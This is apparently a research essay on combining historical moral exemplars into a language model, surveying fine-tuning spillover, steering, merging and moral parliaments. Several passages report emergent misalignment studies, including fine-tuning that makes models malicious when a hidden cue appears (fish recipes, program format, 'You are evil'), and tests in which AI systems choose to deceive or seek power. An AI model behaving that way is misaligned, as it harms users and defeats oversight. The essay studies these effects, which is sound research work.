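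Another model scored the political lean of every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning copy moved right on most subjects and the left-leaning copy moved left, including on everyday matters such as holidays and food. Questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The effect also appeared with material that a company might really use:

| Training answers | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
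|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

Two more copies trained on 100 friendly answers about songs and artists, which contained no politics. The copy that learned to prefer country music still shifted right, and the one that learned to prefer pop, indie and hip-hop shifted left. A copy that learned to be snobbish about classical music gave a dogmatic answer about transgender people but moved left on the environment. Graham and colleagues think this is because a snobbish music professor doesn't clearly belong to either side, which would fit the persona explanation.

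Some answers were extreme. On prompts that invited hard-right views, the country-music copy scored 0.65 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model. The copy trained on left-leaning economics produced an argument that redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it. These answers came from leading questions, however, and the copy trained on right-leaning economics also became more extreme on hard-left prompts, so not all of the change was in one direction. On an existing set of opinion-poll questions, the shifts were small. The score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

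The researchers also put five of the training answers into the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. On new economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. It produced much less on other subjects, and little for right-leaning economics. A developer can use this method as a quick preview by putting five of Stanton's essays in a prompt and asking about immigrant voters. If the answers get worse, fine-tuning will probably make them worse still. If they don't, the developer learns very little, because fine-tuning sometimes caused large shifts where the prompt caused none.

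One remedy is to dilute the exemplar's writings with ordinary text. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers one to one with generic examples of a helpful assistant, which reduced the political shift but did not remove it. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift and still leaned measurably left on all ten of the main subjects. The right-leaning copy shifted measurably on only two of the ten.

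A historical figure's collected works are more varied than the one-sided answers written for the experiments. But Stanton's writings are also much longer than 200 answers and contain far more clues to their author than dry prose about tax rates.

### Good conduct spreads as a whole outlook

The same mechanism can help a developer. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a small model that answered more than 90 per cent of harmful requests unsafely. They wrote four constitutions, or lists of principles, based respectively on consequences, duties, virtuous character and the model's subordination to humanity. For each constitution, they had a larger model criticize and rewrite harmful replies until they met the constitution's principles, then trained the small model on the rewritten replies.

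The researchers trained some versions on replies to a single type of request, either harassment or illegal acts, along with ordinary helpful examples. They removed harassment requests that also involved weapons, and illegal requests that also involved misinformation, to test those subjects separately. Every version became much safer on the full range of harmful requests. Even the worst, which learned subordination from harassment requests alone, had a harmful response rate about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's.

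To check whether these models had only learned to refuse things, Del Pinal and colleagues asked if they would endorse 360 statements, such as one about having a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. The models trained on the consequentialist replies now agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty, and the models trained on duties showed the opposite change. The virtue constitution was a poor test, because the original model already agreed with most statements about virtue. The results for the subordinate models were the least clear, partly because one version hedged so much.

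A few hundred replies about harassment had therefore taught each model a good part of an ethical theory. The study used one small model, and agreeing with a statement is not the same as acting on it. Still, it suggests that Lay's arguments against slavery could make a model more considerate in matters that Lay never discussed. It also means that good conduct comes as part of a whole outlook, so a developer who likes the conduct has to check the rest. (This resembles the unity of the virtues, except that a model may link two traits merely because they often occur together in text.)

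A developer wants a figure's good traits to spread beyond the training topic and the bad ones not to, which is hard to achieve by adjusting the training process. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a trait appears outside the training topic often follows from how well the model learned it within the topic. Two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning reduced the spread mostly because the model learned the trait less well. Changing only the model's later layers worked better for unsafe advice, which spread less for the same amount of learning. For the most part, though, the developer has to control the spread by changing the training texts.

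### Bad traits that an average hides

A failing can come along without making a model worse overall. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of data that are known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. The eight were abuse, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous advice, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and flattery. For each one, they calculated

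(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the remaining room for getting worse that the training used up.

The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average to the few questions that most earlier studies used, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Most of the largest differences were in deception, and about a fifth were in discrimination, which is closest to the failings of Jefferson, Mill, Stanton and Gandhi. A model trained on Stanton could likewise look harmless on a general safety test while treating immigrants with contempt.

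The models also varied widely in how easily they changed. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the most recent, which is encouraging, but Domingues and colleagues note that their fine-tuning method may not have reached much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are older models, so a new one may not respond as strongly to the same texts.

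### Good and bad deeds in a biography

Models also draw on a person's conduct that they have only read about in a prompt. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked eight small models to act as a named person facing a choice, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first described a good, neutral or bad thing the person had done in an unrelated situation. Good deeds generally made the most moral choice more likely, while bad deeds had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the most sensitive model, that choice was 15.4 percentage points more likely after a good deed than after a bad one. The difference between good and bad deeds was statistically clear in five of the eight models.

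Several good deeds usually had more effect than one. When the prompt attributed the deeds to somebody else, the effect shrank in four models, though in three it didn't disappear. So part of the effect depends on who did the deeds, and part may come just from reading about something good.

La Cava and Tagarelli only put the stories in the prompt and didn't train any models on them. If training works similarly, accounts of what Lay did would be worth including alongside his arguments. The weak effect of bad deeds would also somewhat reassure a developer who wants to keep an honest biography of Jefferson in the training set. But the bad deeds in this experiment were ordinary selfishness, and fine-tuning on bad conduct can have very large effects, as it did with the insecure code.

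### Passages in which the same voice rejects the failing

None of these experiments trained a model on a real exemplar's writings with the failings removed. The evidence about countermeasures therefore comes from models trained on other material, such as code, recipes and jokes.

One countermeasure is to add contrasting examples, in which the writer gets the issue right. How well this works depends largely on what the good and bad examples have in common. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave no malicious answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were malicious. The same happened with a mixture containing 20 per cent insecure code. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned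 answers unless a prompt asked for answers in the format of a computer program, in which case 22.3 per cent were misaligned.

Every fish recipe in the training set was poisonous, so fish still reliably predicted poison. A developer would make the same mistake by balancing Stanton's speeches with modern essays about equality. The model could learn to associate respect for immigrants with modern writers and contempt for them with writers like Stanton. It would then pass a test in modern English but express her contempt for immigrants when a user asked about the suffrage movement in the language of 1869. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean examples can even strengthen such a link when they closely resemble the bad ones but lack the cue.

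The contrasting passages therefore need to be in the same voice as the failing, so that the voice no longer predicts it. Some figures wrote such passages themselves. Las Casas's confession that enslaving Africans was unjust is in the same style as his petition for African slaves, and Gandhi's late writings on caste could also provide contrast. Jefferson never took back his suspicion, so a developer would have to invent the passage. Attributing it to an unnamed Virginian of the period would be better than teaching the model a falsehood about Jefferson. What went wrong with the fish implies that same-voice contrast would work better for moral failings, but nobody has tested this.

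Adding good examples can do more than removing bad ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch and asked them to choose between two actions in situations where an AI might deceive people or seek power. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced that to 31 per cent. Keeping the discussion and adding invented documents in which AI systems chose well, with explanations of why, reduced it to 9 per cent. The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the training text.

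Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of this training, so trying the method takes little compute. The good examples also reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent in situations that none of the documents described. However, the documents were about how AI systems behave, and the test asked the model to answer as an AI, whereas a passage by a dead reformer bears less directly on what an assistant should do.

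Training on good examples can also come after training on bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Even with the programming format as a cue, misaligned answers fell to 0.41 per cent. The original model gave none, but this is still a good result for most purposes.

### Criticism and labels

A developer might prefer to leave the failing in and attach a criticism to it, such as a note explaining why Jefferson was wrong about black people. Dated labels in the question helped models pick the corrected text in the tests on European law, but labels in training texts seem to work much less well. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and every model they tested came to believe the claim. Labelling a claim as fiction didn't help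 either, and conversations flagged as malicious could teach a model to behave maliciously. They also found that a model can learn the claim together with its negation, but that further training tends to undo this.

A note above Las Casas's 1516 petition is therefore a weak protection if the petition follows unchanged. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a more thorough approach, in which a model rewrites harmful texts to keep useful facts and explain the harm. The petition would become a paragraph reporting that Las Casas asked for African slaves, what happened to them, and why he came to regret it. A model trained on this paragraph would still learn the history without seeing the slave trade recommended.

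Labels can work differently when they explain the failing instead of criticizing it. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The instruction already explains the trait, so the model doesn't need a new character to account for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on playful, brief replies. When the training instructions called for brevity, the model was almost as playful as after ordinary training but picked up almost none of the brevity. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to keeping one of a writer's traits while dropping another.

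Stanton's speeches might be labeled as the work of a writer who shares the contempt for immigrants common among educated New Yorkers in 1869. But the model still learns the contempt. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that models trained this way on insecure code behaved well by default but turned malicious when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that they write insecure code.

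Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the answers from Hitler's biography with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without any instruction, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler. With that instruction they nearly always did, and some also did so when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A more specific instruction, to answer as a well-known person of the twentieth century might have, worked much better. The Hitler persona then reappeared only when the prompt was very close to the one used in training. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that a label should name the author and the period, not just indicate that the answer will be unusual.

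Labelling everything an author wrote can also confine the insights to the labelled character, along with the failing. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), how far training under one label spreads depends on how close the labelled character is to the model's default one. If "Elizabeth Cady Stanton, 1869" stays far from the assistant, her contempt will mostly stay with that character, but so will her arguments for women's rights. It therefore seems better to label only the passages with the failing and to present the insights without a label, in a voice closer to the assistant's own.

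### Restating the insight in a neutral voice

Rewriting an insight in plain modern prose removes many of the clues to its author. In the earlier calculation, a passage that both characters are equally likely to have written does not change the odds, so support for votes for women stays at 91 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that tone matters this much. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their economics and music answers in the usual style of a chatbot, keeping the content the same, the shifts on other subjects became smaller. They also rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The copy of the model trained on the plain answers became slightly more scientific. The copy trained on the wellness version moved 0.48 towards credulity on questions about health, and it pushed back less when users described dangerous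 delusions. Both versions contained the same facts, so a model can pick up a broader outlook from a writer's style alone.

But a neutral voice doesn't remove the views the argument itself reveals. The economics answers were already dry and academic, yet their consistent preference for one side was enough to shift the model. An argument that slavery is wrong because nobody may own another person reveals little about its author's other views, since almost anyone today would agree with it. Stanton's complaint about ignorant men making laws for educated women expresses contempt however politely it is rewritten. An insight is therefore a good candidate for restating if its reasons also cover the people its author overlooked, but not if it depends on the author's failing.

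Restating an argument also loses some of the experience behind it. Las Casas saw the mines, and his account of them explains why he cared more about the Taíno than his neighbours did. A summary of his argument about just war keeps the logic but leaves out most of that account. One compromise is to restate his arguments but keep the eyewitness passages in his own words, mixed with enough text by other authors that his voice doesn't dominate.

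### Imitations written by a model

Rewriting thousands of passages by hand would take years, so a developer would probably have a language model rewrite them or write new essays in each figure's style. The model might also imitate the figure's failing, but a careful reader can catch that. *Subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it, is harder to catch.

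*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, and even answers with cat puns. Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and some small open models.

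Suppose a developer tells a model to think like Stanton in every respect, but to write only about property law for married women. A reader could find nothing wrong in the essays, but a second model trained on them might still pick up her view of immigrants.

The risk is greatest when the teacher and the student are versions of the same model. Graham and colleagues had Claude write the answers for GPT-4.1 partly for that reason, and a developer can easily take the same precaution. The fine-tuning method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA explains the GPT-4o results.

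Using a different model doesn't help with clues that are visible in the text. Graham and colleagues did this, and their economics answers still changed the trained model's politics. It is also safer not to ask the teacher to play Stanton. A developer can instead give it one of her arguments and ask for a plain restatement, which requires the teacher to understand the argument but not to adopt her other views.

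## Combining by merging, by steering or by keeping separate voices

Training one model on all the exemplars' texts mixes the exemplars from the start. If the model picks up Stanton's contempt for immigrants, a developer has no simple way to remove it. The developer could instead train a separate copy of the model on each exemplar and merge the copies, adjust a model's character while it is running, or keep the exemplars as separate voices that argue over each question.

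### Adding and subtracting parameter changes

*Merging* starts with several copies of one model. The developer fine-tunes one copy on the abolitionist's works and another on the suffragist's, then subtracts the original parameters from each copy's parameters. Suppose one parameter was 0.50 originally, 0.53 after training on the abolitionist and 0.49 after training on the suffragist. The changes are +0.03 and −0.01, and adding both to the original gives 0.52. Doing this for every parameter produces the merged model:

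merged = original + *a* (abolitionist − original) + *b* (suffragist − original).

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to set how strongly each reformer counts, and no further training is necessary.

Subtraction looks like a direct way to remove a failing from a model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning a copy of a model to be biased and then subtracting the resulting parameter change. A developer could fine-tune a copy only on Stanton's speeches of 1869 and subtract that change from a model trained on all her works.

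Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tried both operations on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned ten copies of a small Llama model, one for a high and one for a low level of each trait. By varying how much of a single change they added, they could move the model's agreeableness from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, and for each trait the correlation between the amount added and the score was above 0.9. When they merged changes for all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to 0.58.

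Sun and colleagues blame overlap between the changes. They measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, and found values above 0.3. Randomly dropping half of each change and doubling the rest, which reduces collisions, raised the correlation to 0.65. The comparison with single traits isn't quite fair, though, because they multiplied single changes by up to 2 but combined ones by at most 0.4 each, since larger totals made the model worse at following instructions. Such a narrow range would probably lower the correlation even without interference. Describing the five traits in a prompt gave a correlation of 0.83, higher than any kind of merging.

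Subtraction was less successful. Subtracting the change for high extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as intended. Subtracting the change for *low* extraversion should have raised the score, but it fell slightly, to 2.75. The researchers write that subtracting low-trait changes raised the scores, but the scores they report fell for all five traits. The models also began to answer personality questions by saying that an AI has no feelings. Each change evidently included some general conversational ability as well as the trait, and subtraction removed both. Subtracting Stanton's 1869 speeches could likewise remove much of the model's ability to argue for women's votes.

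In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) found a way to reduce this problem and tested it on moral choices. They had a model write 12,000 dilemmas, each with a conflict between two of three values: honesty, justice and respect for autonomy. For example, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a struggling sibling is lying about homework. After fine-tuning, small Llama models picked the option that fitted a given ranking, such as honesty over justice, more than 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then estimated which part of the parameter change came only from learning to follow the instructions, and removed that part. Subtracting the rest of the change reversed the ranking, so that the model put justice over honesty.

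However, subtraction can reverse a preference instead of removing it. A developer who subtracted too much of Stanton's preference for educated voters might get a model that looks down on educated people. Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to combine two rankings to get a third. Someone who puts honesty above justice, and justice above autonomy, should put honesty above autonomy, but combining the parameter changes for the first two rankings did not reliably produce the third. That is discouraging for questions that require a principle from each reformer, such as who owns the freed woman's pay.

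Merging methods can also favour the majority. One popular method, TIES, checks whether the copies mostly raised or mostly lowered each parameter, and discards the changes that go the other way. The survey recommends it for models with conflicting values because it preserves the dominant signal. But on many issues most historical reformers held the conventional view of their time, so TIES could preserve that view and discard the dissent.

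### Steering with persona vectors

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. To extract a *persona vector*, a developer writes instructions that bring out a trait and others that suppress it, then has the model answer the same questions under both. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

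persona vector = average with the trait − average without it.

When the model is in use, software adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer (one stage of the model's text processing). A larger multiple strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and zero turns steering off. For the abolitionist's insight, the instructions might be to answer as someone who thinks nobody may own another person, and then as someone who accepts slavery. This avoids the clues in the abolitionist's prose, but the vector captures only what the instructions bring out.

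In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) prove conditions under which two persona vectors can work together. They add *λ* times one trait's vector to another trait's vector at full strength, where *c* is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

- **Composition.** If *c* is zero or positive, the model shows both traits once *λ* is at least about 1 − *c*. If *c* is negative, no value of *λ* gives both traits in full.
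- **Negation.** If *c* is zero or negative, a suitable negative *λ* suppresses the second trait and preserves the first. This becomes harder as *c* rises. For traits that overlap somewhat, the theorem guarantees only that the second can be kept below full strength.

The proofs assume that small pushes have roughly proportional effects. The experiments in the paper test a way of measuring personality, so they don't confirm the theorems.

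A two-dimensional example shows where these results come from. The first trait's direction is (1, 0) and the second's is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Each trait's strength is how far the activations have moved along its direction. Adding the first vector gives the second trait a strength of 0.6, so adding only 0.4 of the second vector brings that trait to 1. But subtracting one unit of the second vector moves the activations by (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the first trait by 0.6. The table compares this second direction with an unrelated one, (0, 1), and an opposed one, (−0.6, 0.8).

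| Cosine similarity | Amount of the second vector that brings its trait to 1 | Strength of the first trait then | Effect on the first trait of subtracting one unit of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.24 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.04 | +0.6 |

Traits whose directions overlap in a model are easy to combine, but subtracting one also weakens the other. Lay's bluntness and Woolman's tact probably have opposing directions, which makes them hard to combine in a model, and some philosophers think they are hard to combine in a person too. Stanton's commitment to women's votes and her contempt for uneducated voters appear in the same speeches. If a model has learned to associate them, their directions will overlap, and subtracting the contempt will weaken the commitment.

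A developer can try to avoid this by removing the overlapping part of one vector before using it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares this method with three others. In the example with a similarity of 0.6, subtracting only the part of the second vector at right angles to the first leaves the first trait unchanged, but the push has to be 1.25 times as long as one along the original vector to lower the second trait by one unit. At a similarity of 0.95 it has to be 3.2 times as long, and the assumption that effects are proportional may well fail for pushes that large.

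### How pairs of traits combine in practice

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered the model Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 traits, such as humorous, sarcastic, optimistic and assertive. Another model scored how strongly each reply showed the traits, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair as combining well if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. Of the 171 pairs, 64 combined well. In 67, one trait dominated, and in the other 40 both traits fell by more than 20 points.

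All 40 of those failures were among the 120 pairs in which the model normally shows neither trait. When it normally shows at least one of them, the worst result was that one trait dominated. This is awkward for the proposal because the insights most worth adding are those the model lacks, and two of them together may weaken each other. Adding an insight the model already has, such as that slavery is wrong, should be safe but achieves little. However, Zeng and colleagues ran this test on only one model, with both vectors at the highest strength they used, and some pairs, such as optimistic and somber, would be hard for anyone to combine.

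Steering can also change traits unintentionally. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a vector for nervousness to raise a model's nervousness by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale. Its carelessness rose by 15.4 points, or 18 per cent as much. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the simple geometry above would have predicted 60 per cent. Other pairs of traits interfered even less. For instance, varying the model's compassion changed its extraversion by at most 1.2 points.

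Feng and colleagues think such overlaps reflect associations in the training text, where anxious people are often inattentive too. A more worrying side effect is that a vector for inventiveness, which most people would count as a strength, raised the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 25.3 to 29.8 per cent.

Adding more vectors may cause worse problems. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report that a model became incoherent when they applied several independently computed vectors. Each vector changes the activations that later layers receive, so a vector computed without the others active no longer fits. They got better results by computing each new vector while the earlier ones were already active, but their test replies were at most 20 tokens long, much shorter than a moral argument. *Activation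 Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead extracts a single vector for the whole combination. For the two reformers, that would mean contrasting someone who holds both insights with someone who holds neither.

### From personality to moral insight

Most of these tests concern personality traits, so applying their results to moral insights is an inference. Some research on how models represent moral values supports part of that inference. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) builds steering vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and uses them to shift models' moral behaviour. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for directions for the same five values and liberty in small open models, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.26 between them, compared with 0.013 for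 a matched set of non-moral concepts. If the simple geometry holds, moral values are fairly easy to add, but subtracting one also weakens the others somewhat.

Reblitz-Richardson also found directions for dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as a nurse deciding whether to break protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions of the two values accounted for only a minority of each dilemma's direction. A model may therefore have to learn how to handle a conflict between values separately from the values, and adding two vectors wouldn't teach it that.

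A direction that detects moral content may do something quite different when a developer uses it for steering. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction for moral content made all 14 models tested judge things more negatively, including cases with no moral content.

Even a perfect vector for care would not supply an insight. Las Casas believed that the Africans on sale were lawful captives, and more compassion would not have corrected that belief. He needed facts and an argument, which are easier to put into words than into a vector.

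### Figures who argue before a judge

A developer can keep the arguments as text by prompting a model several times. In the first prompt, the developer supplies the abolitionist's writings and asks how the abolitionist would answer a question. The second prompt does the same for the suffragist. In the third, the developer asks the model to act as a judge, read both answers and write a decision with reasons.

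On the freed woman's pay, the abolitionist would say that wages belong to the person who earned them, but might add that a husband manages his wife's money. The suffragist would say that a wife's property is her own, but might add that this woman should never have been freed. The judge can accept the good part of each answer and reject the rest. Writing out both principles first should help, as in the experiments with invented facts.

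A judge can take half of an answer more easily if it considers one claim at a time. *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) does something similar with five models, each fine-tuned on a different moral value. It splits their answers into single moral claims before combining them, because whole answers may contain incompatible commitments, and blending them may give a diluted or incoherent result. A follow-up, *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026), warns that adding another value helps little if it overlaps too much with the existing ones. For the same reason, adding Banneker to a debate among nine Virginian planters would help more than adding a tenth planter.

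A model playing Jefferson, for example, can invent a position he never held, so each voice should have to quote the passage it relies on. The judge may also favour an answer because of the order in which the answers appear, as models did in the tests on European law. The small Llama models in *Geometry of Values* mostly picked the first option before fine-tuning. Running each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, would reveal this bias.

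The larger worry is the judge's own opinions. A present-day model will reject the abolitionist's view of women because nearly everyone now does. On an issue where today's convention is wrong, the same judge might reject the one figure who was right. It would at least have to answer that figure's argument in writing, so readers could see the flaws in its answer.

### Moral parliaments

A parliament replaces the single judge with a vote. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine delegates who represent the theories and negotiate over what to do.

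Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose to automate this with language models as delegates for duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate writes an answer to a question, and the other delegates edit it in turn to bring it closer to their own theories. Every delegate then scores every finished answer from 0 to 1. The winner is the answer with the highest total,

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃,

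where *s* is a delegate's score and *w* is the weight that the designer gives to its theory.

The delegates could also represent Anna, Ben and Clara, the reformers who were right about slavery, votes for women and animals respectively. Suppose they vote with equal weights on whether women should have the vote. Ben gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0. Anna and Clara mildly prefer the conventional answer, and each give "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6. A simple majority would choose "no", but the totals are 1.8 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no". Scoring therefore lets one person's strong conviction outweigh a weak prejudice that the others share. If Anna and Clara are firmly prejudiced and each give "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9, "no" wins by 1.8 to 1.2. The developer can reverse that by doubling Ben's weight, but must first decide that Ben is the one to trust on this issue. Scoring also gives fanatics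 extra power because they are sure about everything.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not whether the editing produces better answers. They showed three chatbots 40 answers that people had scored under each of the three theories, then asked them to score 20 more. The error was 57.3 per cent lower than with a baseline that asked for a single score and gave no examples. The improvement may have come from the 40 examples rather than the division into theories. The researchers also worry that a delegate might contradict its own theory to win the others' approval, so their design rewards that approval only if the answer still fits the delegate's theory well enough.

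### Exemplars in pairs

*Dialectical Virtue* (Deane and Higgins, 2024), an unpublished conference paper, similarly suggests that teachers have students study exemplars in pairs. Its example is Achilles and Priam in the *Iliad*. Achilles kills Priam's son Hector to avenge a friend, and Priam then begs him for the body. Both men are struggling to feel the right amount of anger, but Priam has to restrain his and Achilles has to find his. A student who reads about only one of them will tend to see a hero or a villain. Reading about both makes it easier to see what each is trying to correct.

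Deane and Higgins leave the final step to the student. They describe how the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dealt with her mother's two instructions, to be independent and to be a lady. She took being a lady to mean not wasting time on anger or envy, which left her more time for the work that made her independent. She could instead have dropped the second instruction, or been independent at work and ladylike at home.

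None of the automated methods clearly reinterprets an ideal. Merging and steering would give a model some independence and some ladylike manners. A parliament might produce a compromise between them, though a delegate could in principle suggest a new interpretation while editing. A judge could too, if its instructions let it revise what an ideal means as well as choose between answers. Jefferson and Banneker are a natural pair for this exercise, because Banneker's letter shows what Jefferson's own words about liberty required of him.

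### What each method keeps and who decides

| Method | Disagreement | Reasons | Attribution | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Lost | Only those the merged model can still state | Lost | The developer, through the amount of each change |
| Steering | Lost | Not in the vector | Lost | The developer, through the strength of each vector |
| Debate before a judge | Kept | Kept | Kept | The judging model |
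| Moral parliament | Kept in the scores | Kept, but edited | Blurred by the editing | The delegates, under weights the developer sets |
| Paired exemplars | Kept | Kept | Kept | The learner |

Attribution matters most when a failing comes to light late, as it did with Jean Vanier. If the exemplars debate as separate voices, a developer can find every decision that relied on what Vanier's voice said and rerun those debates without him. With a merged model, the developer can subtract the change that came from Vanier's writings, though this has side effects. But the developer can't tell which of the model's past answers depended on that change.

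No voting rule removes the need for someone to decide. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points to well-known limits on turning many people's disagreeing values into one ranking. Suppose that three figures rank honesty, justice and autonomy as follows:

- honesty, justice, autonomy
- justice, autonomy, honesty
- autonomy, honesty, justice

Two of the three put honesty above justice, two put justice above autonomy, and two put autonomy above honesty. These majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no overall winner. A parliament that adds up scores avoids the cycle, but it has to assume that 0.6 from one delegate means as much as 0.6 from another. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) argues that a moral assessment should come from reasoning in ordinary language, with steps that people can follow and evaluate. Unlike a total score, a judge's written decision can meet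 that standard.

Debates are slow and expensive because every question takes several long replies. A developer who wants a single fast model could hold debates on a few thousand questions and fine-tune a model on the judge's decisions. The questions could include cases like the hotel owner's, to teach the model when to be blunt and when to be gentle. Someone would need to check the decisions before training, because any blind spot in the judge would appear in all of them.

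## Testing whether the combined model surpasses its sources

The combined model's judgment may be no better than that of the exemplars, however the developer combines them. "Better" can mean several things, so the developer should define success before seeing any of the model's answers.

### Three levels of success

At the lowest level, called transcendence, the model scores higher than the best single figure. At the next, it matches the best figure on each issue. At the highest, it is right on issues that every figure got wrong.

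Suppose again that Anna is always right about slavery, Ben about votes for women and Clara about the treatment of animals, and that each is right 10 per cent of the time on everything else. There is now a fourth issue, child labour, which none of them understood. If the four issues count equally, each figure scores

(1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.325.

A model that always followed the right figure would be right every time on three issues. On child labour it would have nobody better to follow, so under ordinary sampling it would be right 10 per cent of the time and score

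(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.775.

Only a new insight about child labour can take a model higher than that.

| Model | Slavery | Votes for women | Animals | Child labour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Anna | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Equal mixture, ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Equal mixture, low temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect selection, ordinary sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.775 |
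| Fairly good at everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The model that is fairly good at everything has the highest average in the table and an insight about child labour that all three figures lacked, but it is worse than Anna on slavery. It reaches the lowest level and makes progress on the highest, but does not reach the middle one. A developer therefore needs the score for each issue as well as the average.

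### Running the test

Readers should finish scoring the figures before anyone sees the model's answers. The figures can't answer new questions, so readers have to score them from their writings, one issue at a time. If a figure never mentioned an issue, readers should leave it out of that figure's score. Counting silence as an error would make Lay, who left one book, look much worse than he was, and the model would beat him too easily.

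The model then answers questions about the same issues in fresh wording, because a model can recite a passage without being able to apply it. Models can be too sensitive to wording or not sensitive enough. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but models rated the two campaigns as about equally moral. Newer models may do better, but the test should include some rewordings that keep the meaning and others that change a word or two so that the right answer is reversed.

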